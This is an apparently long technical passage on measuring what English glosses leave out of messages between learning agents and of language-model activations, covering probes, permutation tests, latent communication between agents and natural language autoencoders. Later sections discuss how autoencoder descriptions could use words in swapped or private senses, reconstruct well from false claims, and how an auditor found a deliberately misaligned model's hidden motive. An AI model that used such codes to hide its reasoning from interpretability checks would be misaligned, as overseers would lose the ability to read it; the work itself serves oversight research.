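$$I_{\mathcal V}(G\to X)=H_{\mathcal V}(X)-H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid G),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(X)$ is the lowest log loss for predictors that receive nothing. The family must include the option of ignoring the input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If it contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

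Suppose the scout sends a vector that encodes the battery level in whether its first two numbers have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. A linear model only adds up weighted inputs, so it cannot detect whether two signs agree and extracts nothing about the battery. A small network with one hidden layer can extract the whole bit. If B were linear, the gap would be zero and the gloss would seem complete.

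Restricting the family also makes the estimate more reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is not too complex and its losses are bounded, an estimate of usable information from *N* samples is close to the true value, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. McAllester and Stratos's ceiling does not rule this out, because the estimate covers only the information that one kind of listener can extract, not all the information present.

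Usable information also violates the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code, which contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text but is useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decryption adds no information but makes much of it usable. A gloss does the same for a person, who may learn two bits from "Aisle blocked, load heavy" and nothing from the vector it describes. The gloss is more usable even though it contains no more information than the vector and may contain less. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Data Checklist* about features that a program computes from a text.

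The amount of reasoning a listener can do also matters. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent sent a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compact code, and a reader had to look up one entry. The message always contained the whole table. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with room for 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and all 25 with room for 32,768. The difference is only three questions, but the message, prompt and model were the same in both runs.

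### Why the second predictor also needs the gloss

Predictor B gets both the gloss and the message, so the gap between the predictors shows what the gloss omits. If B got the message alone, anything the gloss added would offset what it omitted. In the ceiling camera example, the gloss omits the battery and adds the floor, so the two would cancel and the gap would be zero instead of one bit.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *Conditional probing* to study the layers of language models. A *probe* is a small predictor that tries to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. Most words have only one common part of speech, so a probe can do well from the word's identity alone. A layer might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "record", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe on that layer alone would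 score lower than a probe on the word alone, even though the layer holds the information the word lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the word's basic vector and another on that vector joined to the layer's activations. For glosses, the basic vector corresponds to the gloss and the layer to the message.

The choice of design changed the results for ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take context into account. Subtracting the results of separate probes gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond the word itself for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The joint probe gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the second layer's apparent shortfall came from information about the word itself that the layer had dropped. For sentiment in the first layer, the joint probe gave 0.17 bits and subtraction gave 0.18. In theory the joint figure cannot be lower,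 because a probe with both inputs can ignore the basic vector. Differences of 0.01 bits in this experiment are therefore too small to interpret.

The estimated loss is rarely exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold below which it counts as none. Zhang and colleagues normally use 0.01 bits. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, they found 0.649 bits of usable information about the label in the full tweets and 0.563 bits in a list of offensive words alone. The difference of 0.086 bits is above their usual threshold, so the offensive words don't count as sufficient, but they would under a threshold of 0.1 bits, which Zhang and colleagues consider reasonable for some purposes.

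It also helps to know how much the sender could have conveyed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) pairs the baseline's score with a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input supports. For a gloss, the experimenter could estimate this ceiling by training another predictor on everything the sender observed. If those observations provide only 0.2 bits of information about some fact, a residual of 0.1 bits is a large omission.

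Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, apply the method to written rationales, in which a language model explains its answer to a question. Earlier measures asked whether a rationale helps another model to predict the answer. As *RORA* (2024) points out, a rationale can score very well on such a test by simply restating the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore build a vacuous rationale *b* for each question, which puts the question and answer together in a sentence such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score of a real rationale *r* for answer *y* is what it adds to that sentence:

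$$\text{REV}=-\log g'[b](y)+\log g[r,b](y),$$

where $g'$ and $g$ are predictors trained without and with the rationale. On a set of common-sense questions, two older measures based on accuracy gave the vacuous rationales high scores, and REV gave them low ones. All three measures ranked rationales written by people highest.

REV measures what a text adds to a baseline, while residual information is what a message adds to a text. Both measurements depend on giving the second predictor everything the first one had. A rationale for a wrong answer can score well on REV if it offers new support for that answer, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside REV.

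### Finding the distinctions that are missing

A gap of one bit shows that the glosses leave something out, but not what. One way to find out is to take all the reports with the same gloss, such as "Aisle blocked, load heavy", and check whether the signal still predicts the state. In this group, signal 1 always goes with a low battery and signal 2 never does, so the gloss leaves out whether the battery is low.

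A permutation test can check whether the pattern is a coincidence, as it may be with noisy data. The experimenter shuffles the messages among the reports that share a gloss, measures how well they predict the state, and repeats this many times. If the real pairing predicts the state better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the messages carry information about the state that the gloss omits. If a gloss merges only true synonyms, shuffling makes no difference. The test can therefore distinguish omissions from harmless merging, which code loss cannot do.

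Free text makes the grouping harder, since almost every gloss is unique and a group of one has nothing to shuffle. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) handles the general problem by dividing the conditioning values into bins and shuffling within each bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), which shares the main title, lets the choice of bins depend on the data. For glosses, a bin would hold sentences with similar meanings. If a bin mixed "load heavy" with "load light", the messages in it would predict the weight of the load, and the test would wrongly indicate that the glosses had omitted it.

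Another way is to run the two predictors separately for each attribute. For the scout, the gap would be close to zero for the aisle and the load and close to 1 bit for the battery. The baseline should be the information the messages convey about each attribute. In the 2021 game of coloured shapes by Ohmer and colleagues, the messages conveyed a little under 1 bit about an attribute the agents' vision did not favour, so a gloss that named only the favoured attribute would lose that much for each of the other two. Even agents whose vision the researchers had not altered favoured colour, so it isn't safe to assume that a code treats attributes equally unless it was designed to.

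Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, scored a learned code against several candidate meanings. An aerial robot could see which of four sectors held a goal, and sent two-bit signals to a ground vehicle that had to drive there. The signals carried information about the sector (with a score of 0.176) and almost as much about the direction in which the vehicle should steer (0.167). They also carried a little about distance (0.021) and elapsed time (0.011). A gloss that named only the sector, the obvious choice, might therefore omit something about steering. The scores don't show how much, because the sector and the steering direction overlap. An experimenter could find out by comparing how well the steering direction can be predicted from the sector alone and from the sector and the signal together.

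Separate scores for each attribute miss information about combinations, as they did for the glosses that merged signal 1 with signal 8. In Chu and Shen's example, a customer orders one of two types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. A message that conveys only that the two match gives no information about either type by itself, but 1 bit about the pair. A gloss that left this out would look complete for both attributes.

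Predicting the whole state at once catches the missing bit, and adding the attributes one at a time locates it. By the chain rule,

$$I(X_1,X_2;M\mid G)=I(X_1;M\mid G)+I(X_2;M\mid G,X_1).$$

The experimenter estimates the last term by giving both predictors the true value of the first attribute. For the connectors, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. The terms always sum to the total, but the size of each depends on the order of the attributes. Estimating these terms takes much less work than testing every combination, since twenty attributes have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

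### The receiver, an outside model and a person

All these numbers depend on who is listening. For the scout, and assuming that the carrier cannot read English and the person cannot read the code, the usable information is:

| Listener | From the signal (bits) | From the gloss (bits) | Added by the signal to the gloss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier robot | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| An outside model trained on both | 3 | 2 | 1 |
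| A person | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column shows the residual information for each listener. It is zero for the person because seeing the signal as well as the gloss does not help them. This is not evidence that the translation is complete, since a test with people alone could never detect an omission. This part of the measurement therefore needs a model that has learned the code.

Finding out how people interpret the glosses requires human readers. If they assign probabilities to the possible states, subtracting predictor A's log loss from theirs gives an estimate of the misreading error. A program that imitates people, like the model human in Andreas and colleagues' experiments, is cheaper than human readers, but its own mistakes are then attributed to the gloss.

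The receiving agent is the natural choice for evaluating the message. In a reference game it already gives a probability to each candidate, so its log loss is simple to compute. But it usually cannot read English, so it can't serve as predictor A. It may also do better than an outside model because it has information the outside model lacks. Chauhan and Bera's vehicles reached the goal 98 percent of the time with their own partners, but a decoder that guessed the sector from the code was right only 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent for always naming the most common sector. The vehicle has access to its own position and receives new signals as it drives, which probably explains much of the difference. A fair comparison requires giving the outside model the same context as the receiver.

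A trained listener has to learn each code afresh. Chauhan and Bera trained 25 sender-receiver pairs separately, and the success rate fell to 14 percent when they matched senders with receivers from other pairs. A decoder fitted to one pair's code named the right sector 27 percent of the time on the other pairs' codes. With the best relabelling of symbols they could find, it was right 42 percent of the time, still below the rate for always giving the most common answer. A predictor trained on a mixture of codes might therefore recover little information from messages that are clear to their own receivers.

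### Information that the receiver never uses

Information in a message may have no effect on the receiver, as when Kharitonov and colleagues' receivers ignored messages they did not need. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, by Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, distinguishes two conditions for communication. *Positive signalling* means that a sender's messages are statistically related to what the sender observes or does. *Positive listening* means that the messages change the receiver's behaviour. An outside model that predicts the state from messages tests only for positive signalling.

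Their agents played simple two-player games in which each player picks an action and a table gives the reward for every combination. The rewards changed at random every round, and both agents could see them. The agents exchanged symbols before acting. After training, an agent's symbol carried information about its next action. In the smallest games, the mutual information between symbol and action was 0.202.

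The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before it arrived. No agent could learn anything from its partner's messages, yet the score was still 0.198. This happened because each agent chose its symbol and its action from the same internal layer, which had learned to sort situations by the best action. Almost any way of choosing a symbol from that layer will reflect the action too, and the score was 0.171 even when the part that chose the symbols was untrained. With separate networks for symbols and actions, the score fell to 0.028.

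The messages were also redundant. When Lowe and colleagues trained predictors of an agent's action, leaving out its message did not significantly change their accuracy, because the table of rewards already gave the same information. A predictor of the kind described above would therefore measure positive information in these messages only if its inputs left out the rewards. Similarly, when two of Chauhan and Bera's simulated humanoids carried an object by fixed handles, even an unrestricted channel raised the success rate by only 0.001, because each could already sense what the other was doing.

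Lowe and colleagues measure listening by giving the receiver each possible message in turn, while holding its situation fixed, and recording how the probabilities of its actions change. They calculate the mutual information between message and action within each situation, and call the average the *causal influence of communication*. In 89 percent of the smallest games and 99.9 percent of the largest, this measure was within 2 percent of the value it takes when messages have no effect.

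The calculation should be done separately for each situation. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. If rewards are random, the best reply to a given announcement is one action in half the games and the other action in the rest. Pooled over all games, the receiver's actions look unrelated to the messages, even though it uses every one. Replacing messages with zeros is also a poor test, because a network may fail on such an unfamiliar input even if its usual messages carry no useful information.

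This kind of test applies directly to glosses. The experimenter holds the carrier's situation fixed and swaps signal 1 for signal 2, which has the same gloss. If the carrier stops heading for the charger, it was relying on a distinction that the gloss leaves out. If *R* is the receiver's response and *C* its context, the size of this *used loss* is

$$I(R;M\mid G,C),$$

with each message drawn at random from those that share the gloss. When the battery is low on half the trips and the carrier always reacts to it, the used loss is 1 bit. If the carrier ignores the battery, the used loss is zero while the loss about the state is still 1 bit.

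The relevant figure depends on the reader's purpose. A supervisor who wants to predict the carrier's behavior needs the used loss. An investigator who wants to know what the scout detected needs the loss about the state, whether or not the carrier used that information. Anyone who plans to send the same signals to a different robot also needs the loss about the state.

The basic definition of positive listening is too weak for either purpose because an agent can satisfy it by reacting to a single message. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) proposes a graded version that counts how many distinctions the receiver responds to. For agents built from language models, *Draft-KV* (2026) reports that messages from unrelated questions changed accuracy by at most 0.60 points, even where communication had added 15.44 points. *When Does Latent Communication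 Pay?* (2026) requires a test with messages swapped in this way before crediting a gain to a message's content.

Lowe and colleagues calculate a message's causal influence only on the receiver's next action. A carrier that hears of a low battery might finish its delivery and turn towards the charger several minutes later. The test would then show no influence unless the experimenter followed the carrier for the rest of the trip.

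## How much of a vector survives in English

Most of the codes measured so far are small, but when large language models pass vectors to each other, one message can contain thousands of numbers. How much a vector can hold is a poor guide to how much a particular message conveys. The usual argument that an English version must lose nearly all of the message is therefore weak, because it only compares how much a vector and a word can hold.

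### Fifteen bits against forty thousand

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys 18 systems that use latent messages and sets out the argument. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It picks the token from a fixed vocabulary, so a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits. The model makes that choice from a *hidden state*, the activation that comes out of a layer, which typically has at least 4,096 numbers. Liu puts its raw capacity at over 40,000 bits and concludes that writing a token compresses the hidden state by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, cite nearly the same figures. (As a measure of storage, 40,000 is if anything low, since 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each take up 131,072 bits.)

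But a message has many tokens. A hundred tokens can hold at least 1,500 bits, and about 2,700 can hold 40,000. Liu acknowledges this and states the practical concern more modestly, saying that the sender may leave out its uncertainty and the alternatives it considered when messages have to be short.

A vector's capacity can also exceed the information it conveys. If the scout replaced its eight signals with eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a message would still convey 3 bits, because only eight messages would be possible. A language model computes its hidden state from the preceding text by a fixed rule, so there cannot be more distinct hidden states than texts. After a prompt of 20 tokens, the hidden state conveys at most 340 bits about the prompt.

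Denamganaï proves a general version of this with the data-processing inequality. For any fact that the transcript determines, an activation carries no more information than the transcript, and a description of the activation carries no more than the activation. The activation can give a reader information beyond the transcript only about the model itself, such as a disposition acquired in training, and only if the reader doesn't know the model's weights.

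The capacity argument is right about one omission, the model's uncertainty. A model that gives "left" a probability of 60 percent and "right" 40 percent may write only "left", although its hidden state reflected both. This loss is avoidable, because the model could have written "probably left" in English.

### Swapping in a message about another problem

A receiver may also make no use of what a latent message contains. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this on a system called LatentMAS, in which one model passes another its key-value cache. The cache holds the intermediate results that a model stores for each token, and it lets the receiver continue as if it had done the sender's reading and thinking itself. Holding everything else fixed, they gave the receiver one of four things:

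- no message
- a message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different problem in the same test
- a message that the receiver had produced for itself, with the same amount of computation
- the real message.

The net effect of communication is the receiver's accuracy with the real message minus its accuracy with none. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{real}-\text{none}=(\text{unrelated}-\text{none})+(\text{real}-\text{unrelated}).$$

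The first part is the effect that an unrelated message also has, and the second comes from content specific to the problem. The table gives both in percentage points for two sizes of the open model Qwen3, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and science questions (ARC-Challenge).

| Test | Model | Problems | Net effect | Kept by an unrelated message | From problem-specific content |
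|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, receiving any latent message lowered the 4B model's score by about 6 points, and the content of the right message raised it by about 5. The net effect of −1.00 alone obscures the benefit of the content. The 95 percent confidence intervals for both parts exclude zero. Both signs reverse for the 8B model, but 60 problems are too few to establish them.

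The opposite mistake is easy to make on MATH-500, where the 4B model gained 15 points from communication and kept more than half of that gain when the message was about another problem. Some of the gain it kept may still come from information, such as the fact that the task is competition mathematics, but none of it can come from information about the problem at hand. A gloss that left out everything specific to the problem could therefore lose only the other 6.67 points (interval 0.42 to 12.50).

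A further check compares the sender's message with one the receiver wrote itself. On GSM8K, the 4B model did 2 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be chance. The sender's message was therefore about the right problem but perhaps conveyed nothing that the receiver could not work out alone. On MATH-500, the 8B model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own, but only 1.88 points better than with an unrelated one. A message about a different problem therefore helped the receiver about 8 points more than its own message about the right one. This result is strange and comes from a single run on 40 problems, so it needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

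### Comparing text with vectors

If vectors preserve what text loses, agents that exchange vectors should do better than agents that exchange text. Du and colleagues built a system called Interlat to test this on Alfworld, a set of simulated household tasks. One model writes a plan, and a second model tries to carry out the task. The second model receives the last-layer hidden states from which the first model produced the plan's words, instead of the words themselves. A small trained adapter converts these states into a form the second model can read. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the second model was Qwen2.5-7B.

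| What the receiver got | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the plan | 70.48 | 65.42 |
| The plan as text | 64.29 | 62.44 |
| Nothing | 62.14 | 62.19 |
| Hidden states from another task | 61.43 | 61.94 |

On seen tasks, hidden states raised the success rate by about 8 points and text raised it by 2. The receiver had been trained to use hidden states, so the 6-point difference does not measure how much information English lost. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model on written plans. It completed 67.14 percent of seen tasks and 64.93 percent of unseen ones, which narrows the gap with hidden states to 3.3 and 0.5 points. On a mathematics benchmark, the model fine-tuned on written plans did better than Interlat overall (38.35 against 36.88 percent) but slightly worse on the hardest problems.

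The control with another task's hidden states suggests that the receiver did use the content of its messages. The training encouraged this result, however, because it rewarded the receiver for responding differently to matched and mismatched messages. Another control is more troubling. When the researchers sent random vectors that matched the real ones only in their summary statistics, the receiver completed 65.71 percent of seen tasks, more than it did with the written plan. No one would say that noise preserves more of the plan than English does. (A smaller receiver did much worse with the same kind of noise than with text.)

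Interlat's vectors were also highly redundant. Du and colleagues trained a model to replace the dozens or hundreds of hidden states in a plan with as few as eight, and performance remained competitive.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, avoid training the receiver. They take the final 64 hidden states of a message, rotate and rescale them to resemble the vectors the receiver normally gets for words, and place them before the receiver's prompt. They tested this on teams of four agents, using four models and up to eight tasks. StateBridge scored best or tied for best in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

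StateBridge's advantage over text depends on the task. On medical questions, it beat text with every model, by 3.3 to 10.3 points. On GSM8K, it tied with text for one model (89.8 percent each), lost for two (91.2 against 92.3, and 90.2 against 92.4) and won for one (86.5 against 85.7). Even the largest gain may not measure lost information, because most of it arose from discussion in text making the team worse than one agent. On the medical questions, Qwen3-32B scored 77.0 percent in a team that used text, 87.3 percent in a team that used StateBridge and 86.0 percent alone.

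A message that carries more data is not always more useful. With OLMo3-7B, teams that passed whole caches averaged 55.1 percent over five tasks, while teams that used text averaged 73.9 percent. The caches held far more data than the text, but the receiver evidently could not use it well.

All these experiments replace text with vectors, which changes both the information sent and how well the receiver can read it. Adding the vectors to the text instead isolates the information that the text leaves out. Interlat is well suited to this because its hidden states and its written plan come from the same run of the same model. An experimenter could train one receiver on the plan and another on both the plan and the hidden states, then measure how much better the second predicts the correct actions.

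### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, come closer to translating a vector. They describe activations inside a single model. An activation is a message only if one agent sends it to another, but the same measures apply if we treat the activation as the message and its description as the gloss. The state can then be anything the activation might be about, such as the text so far or what the model will do next.

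One copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, describes the activation, and another, the *reconstructor*, rebuilds it from the description alone. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one word's vector, and it writes up to a few hundred tokens. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first have Claude, Anthropic's model, summarise short pieces of text, then train both halves on pairs of summaries and activations. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from this starting point. In early experiments without the first stage, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

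The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*. If *h* is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, then

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

A reconstructor that always outputs the average vector scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. At a score of 0.75, the average squared error is a quarter of what it would be without any description.

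The score covers only part of the information in the model. The method rescales every activation to the same length, so it ignores any information in the length. Later layers also use the activations of earlier words, so, as Denamganaï points out, a single activation doesn't determine what the model does next, and neither would a perfect description of it.

### Why variance is not bits

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses the fraction of variance explained to quantify "how much information a verbalization preserves". This fraction is not the share of bits preserved, though it is natural to read a score between 0 and 1 that way.

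Suppose the scout sends a vector of three numbers. The first is 10 if the aisle is blocked and −10 if it is clear, the second is 10 for a heavy load and −10 for a light one, and the third is 1 for a low battery and −1 otherwise. The variances are 100, 100 and 1. A gloss that leaves out the battery explains 200/201 of the variance, or 99.5 percent, while one that leaves out the load explains 101/201, or 50 percent, even though each loses 1 of the 3 bits. If the carrier will run out of power without a charger, leaving out the battery is more dangerous than leaving out the load, despite the higher share of variance explained.

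The score measures how far apart vectors are, while bits measure how well a listener can tell them apart. A later layer can amplify a small difference between vectors, so a distinction that contributes almost nothing to the variance can still greatly affect what the model does.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that a description can even convey information without improving the best possible score at all. The squared distance between two vectors *h* and *u* of length 1 is $2-2\,h\cdot u$. If the activations that fit a description have the average μ, the expected error of guessing *u* is $2-2\,\mu\cdot u$, and the best guess points in the direction of μ. So

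$$\min_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb E\,\|h-u\|^2=2-2\,\|\mu\|.$$

The smallest possible error depends only on the average of the remaining possibilities. If the activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability, the description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions and so conveys 1 bit. But the average of right and left is zero, as is the average of all four, so the smallest possible error is 2 with or without the description, and a verbaliser gets no reward for writing it.

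Lek and colleagues propose a different reward. They add noise to the activation, and the reconstructor must remove it using the description. If the noisy vector lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the original is horizontal is enough to identify it as "right", so the description receives a reward.

The original score is still useful, because it often rises along with the information a reader can get. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a language model a question about one text, such as who lent the book, and gave it the description of either that text or its near twin. They then measured the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gave the right answer in the two cases. A description that mentioned only the lending of a book would score zero. For three open models, the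 measure started at about 0.9 to 1.6 bits and reached 1.7 to 3.5 bits within the first few hundred training steps. The increase shows that the descriptions came to convey details specific to each text, but these are not bits of mutual information, since the ratio also grows when the wrong description misleads the reader.

### When words swap meanings

A high reconstruction score is also limited as evidence about a translation because, as Denamganaï proves, the score would not change if the words in the descriptions consistently meant something else.

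Take any rule σ that turns each possible text into a different one and can be undone, such as swapping "blocked" and "clear" wherever they occur. Let the verbaliser (AV) apply the rule to everything it writes, and let the reconstructor (AR) undo the rule before it reads. Then

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV})=\mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}.$$

The two changes cancel, so every activation leads to the same reconstruction as before, and every score that depends only on the reconstructions stays the same. But a person who reads the altered descriptions will believe that blocked aisles are clear. Therefore, no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee any level of understanding in a human reader.

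Mutual information also fails to detect misreading, as swapping words in the scout's glosses showed. In the terms used for comparing beliefs, such a swap omits nothing, so all of the reader's loss is misreading. The reconstructor never misreads the verbaliser's words in this way because it has learned how the verbaliser uses them.

The proof shows what could happen, but trained autoencoders may still mostly use words in their ordinary senses. Denamganaï notes that good reconstruction and good understanding might occur together in the systems that training produces. The first stage of training and the penalty for drift both pull the verbaliser towards normal English.

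Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by altering the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained. This rules out most codes that depend on exact wording. The test would not reveal a swap of whole concepts, because a reconstructor that decoded "blocked" as "clear" might decode "obstructed" and the French "bloqué" the same way.

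A better test of that is whether the expected word appears. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations by arithmetic, such as "king minus man plus woman", and used released autoencoders to describe the result. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions for four models named the target word ("queen" in this example). The descriptions rarely mentioned the subtracted word. So at least for single common words, the descriptions use English in the ordinary way.

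### Two autoencoders with nearly the same score

Longer claims are much less reliable. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with the same code and data. In the opening stage, they had Claude write its usual descriptions for the first autoencoder, but told it to write related text in which every statement was false for the second. For example, an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art became a text about a craft from Portuguese fishing villages.

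They then had another version of Claude split the finished autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judge whether each claim was true of its text. They call the claims that passed "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows for certain what an activation represents.

| Claude's opening descriptions | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims before reconstruction training | Plausible claims at the end |
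|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder explains almost as much variance with about a tenth as many plausible claims. This shows that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself produce descriptions that a reader can take at face value. As Denamganaï notes, it is not an example of the relabelling in the proof, because the two autoencoders differ in more than their choice of words.

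Zhang and Turner suggest two ways that descriptions containing false claims could still explain the variance. The first is that a few true details account for most of the variance explained. Even when Claude wrote nonsense, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Descriptions usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about that word. According to earlier work they cite, removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. They also trained an autoencoder that started from the final paragraphs alone, and it explained 0.67 of the variance.

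A rough calculation also suggests that a few features account for most of the variance. The descriptions had at most 150 tokens, or about 2,600 bits. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 numbers. If these were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rate-distortion theory would require ½ log₂(1/0.3), or 0.87 bits, per number to explain 0.70 of the variance. That is about 3,100 bits in total, more than a description can hold. The activations must therefore have more structure than this, probably with most of the variance in relatively few directions. A description can score well by covering those directions and omitting the rest.

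The second explanation is that false claims can carry information. If the verbaliser tends to write about Portuguese fishing villages when the text concerns Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn the connection. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a related pattern in an audit of 1,517 claims from a released autoencoder for the same model. The audit altered individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. In some cases the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim. An ordinary reader will take such a claim literally and be misled.

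Some autoencoders are more reliable than these two. Zhang and Turner used one small, rather old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. They cite Anthropic's figures for its Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, whose claims were plausible 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. That autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of Zhang and Turner's, which is further evidence that the score is a poor measure of whether the claims are true.

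Findings differ on how training affects the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed about the same. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the variance explained rose. In the finished autoencoders' descriptions, 78 to 84 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that read only them correctly answered 78 to 84 percent of simple classification questions about the texts.

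### Reading for themes

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short account for general readers from the method's creators at Anthropic, warns about false details. It recommends reading descriptions for their themes, not for single claims, and checking findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. It came out in May, before Zhang and Turner did their work that summer, so it is not a direct reply to them, but it is the best available answer.

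Some evidence supports the advice. Besides the higher accuracy for themes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this was only a weak guide to whether an individual claim was true.

Checking has been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its descriptions kept referring to Russian well before it replied. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic reports that the investigator succeeded 12 to 15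 percent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools.

Reading the verbaliser's descriptions for themes protects against additions and misstatements, but it doesn't help with omissions. If the verbaliser never mentions a distinction, it won't appear in the themes, even when the analysis is repeated on neighbouring words. Finding omissions requires testing whether the descriptions convey facts known from another source.

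### A writer's native language

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports tests of this kind on three facts that a model might use to predict the next word but would seldom state: the native language of someone writing in English (one of nine), the age group of a blog's author, and the period in which a book was written. Mossing also worked on the original method.

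They asked Qwen3-8B to identify each fact from the text itself and, separately, from only an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of the model's activations, taken from random points in the text. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, the model was more accurate with the descriptions.

The descriptions cannot contain more information about the writer than the text does, because the autoencoder derived them from activations the model computed from that text. They made the information easier to use, as decryption does for a coded message. The result does not show how explicit the information was in the activations, because the verbaliser may have inferred some of it.

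Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger reader, was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was from the descriptions, so the texts contained information that Qwen did not get from the descriptions. Some of it may never have reached the activations, some may have been in the activations but not in the descriptions, and Qwen may have failed to use the rest.

The scores also changed in different ways during training. Bazzani and Mossing followed several evaluations through 500 rounds, and all of them improved sharply in the first 100. After that, the descriptions became better at revealing a word that a model had learned to conceal, but worse at conveying a book's period and the technique behind a mathematical answer. The reconstructions continued to improve, so the reconstruction score alone would not have shown this decline.

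The researchers offer three explanations for information that fails to appear:

- The activation doesn't contain it. This may be why the score for a blogger's age stopped rising early, since even Opus 4.8 found age harder to infer from the text than the other two facts.
- The activation contains it, but mentioning it does little for the reconstruction. As training continues, the verbaliser may drop such facts in favour of ones that explain more variance.
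- Mentioning it would help, but the verbaliser hasn't yet learned to do so.

The test with two predictors would separate the first explanation from the other two, because it would show whether the activation contains information about the writer's native language that the description lacks. Denamganaï similarly used a probe to check whether a model's activations showed that a hint had caused its answer.

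The autoencoder's input also limits what its descriptions can include. The standard version describes one layer, and for six of the secret words it did better when given an earlier layer than the one it had trained on. A version that Bazzani and Mossing trained on 28 layers at once recovered those words more often. It still had to rebuild only one layer, however, so training did little to reward descriptions of anything that mattered only in the others.

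The researchers also tried to reduce false claims by having a language model reward claims that were true of the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Doing it only in 50 extra rounds at the end made them considerably more accurate. The other scores held up, except that the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

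## How a gloss can sound right and hide what was communicated

An incomplete gloss can score high for four common reasons: averages hide rare states, nobody thought to name some features, the translator fills in likely details, or the test's wrong answers are too easy to reject.

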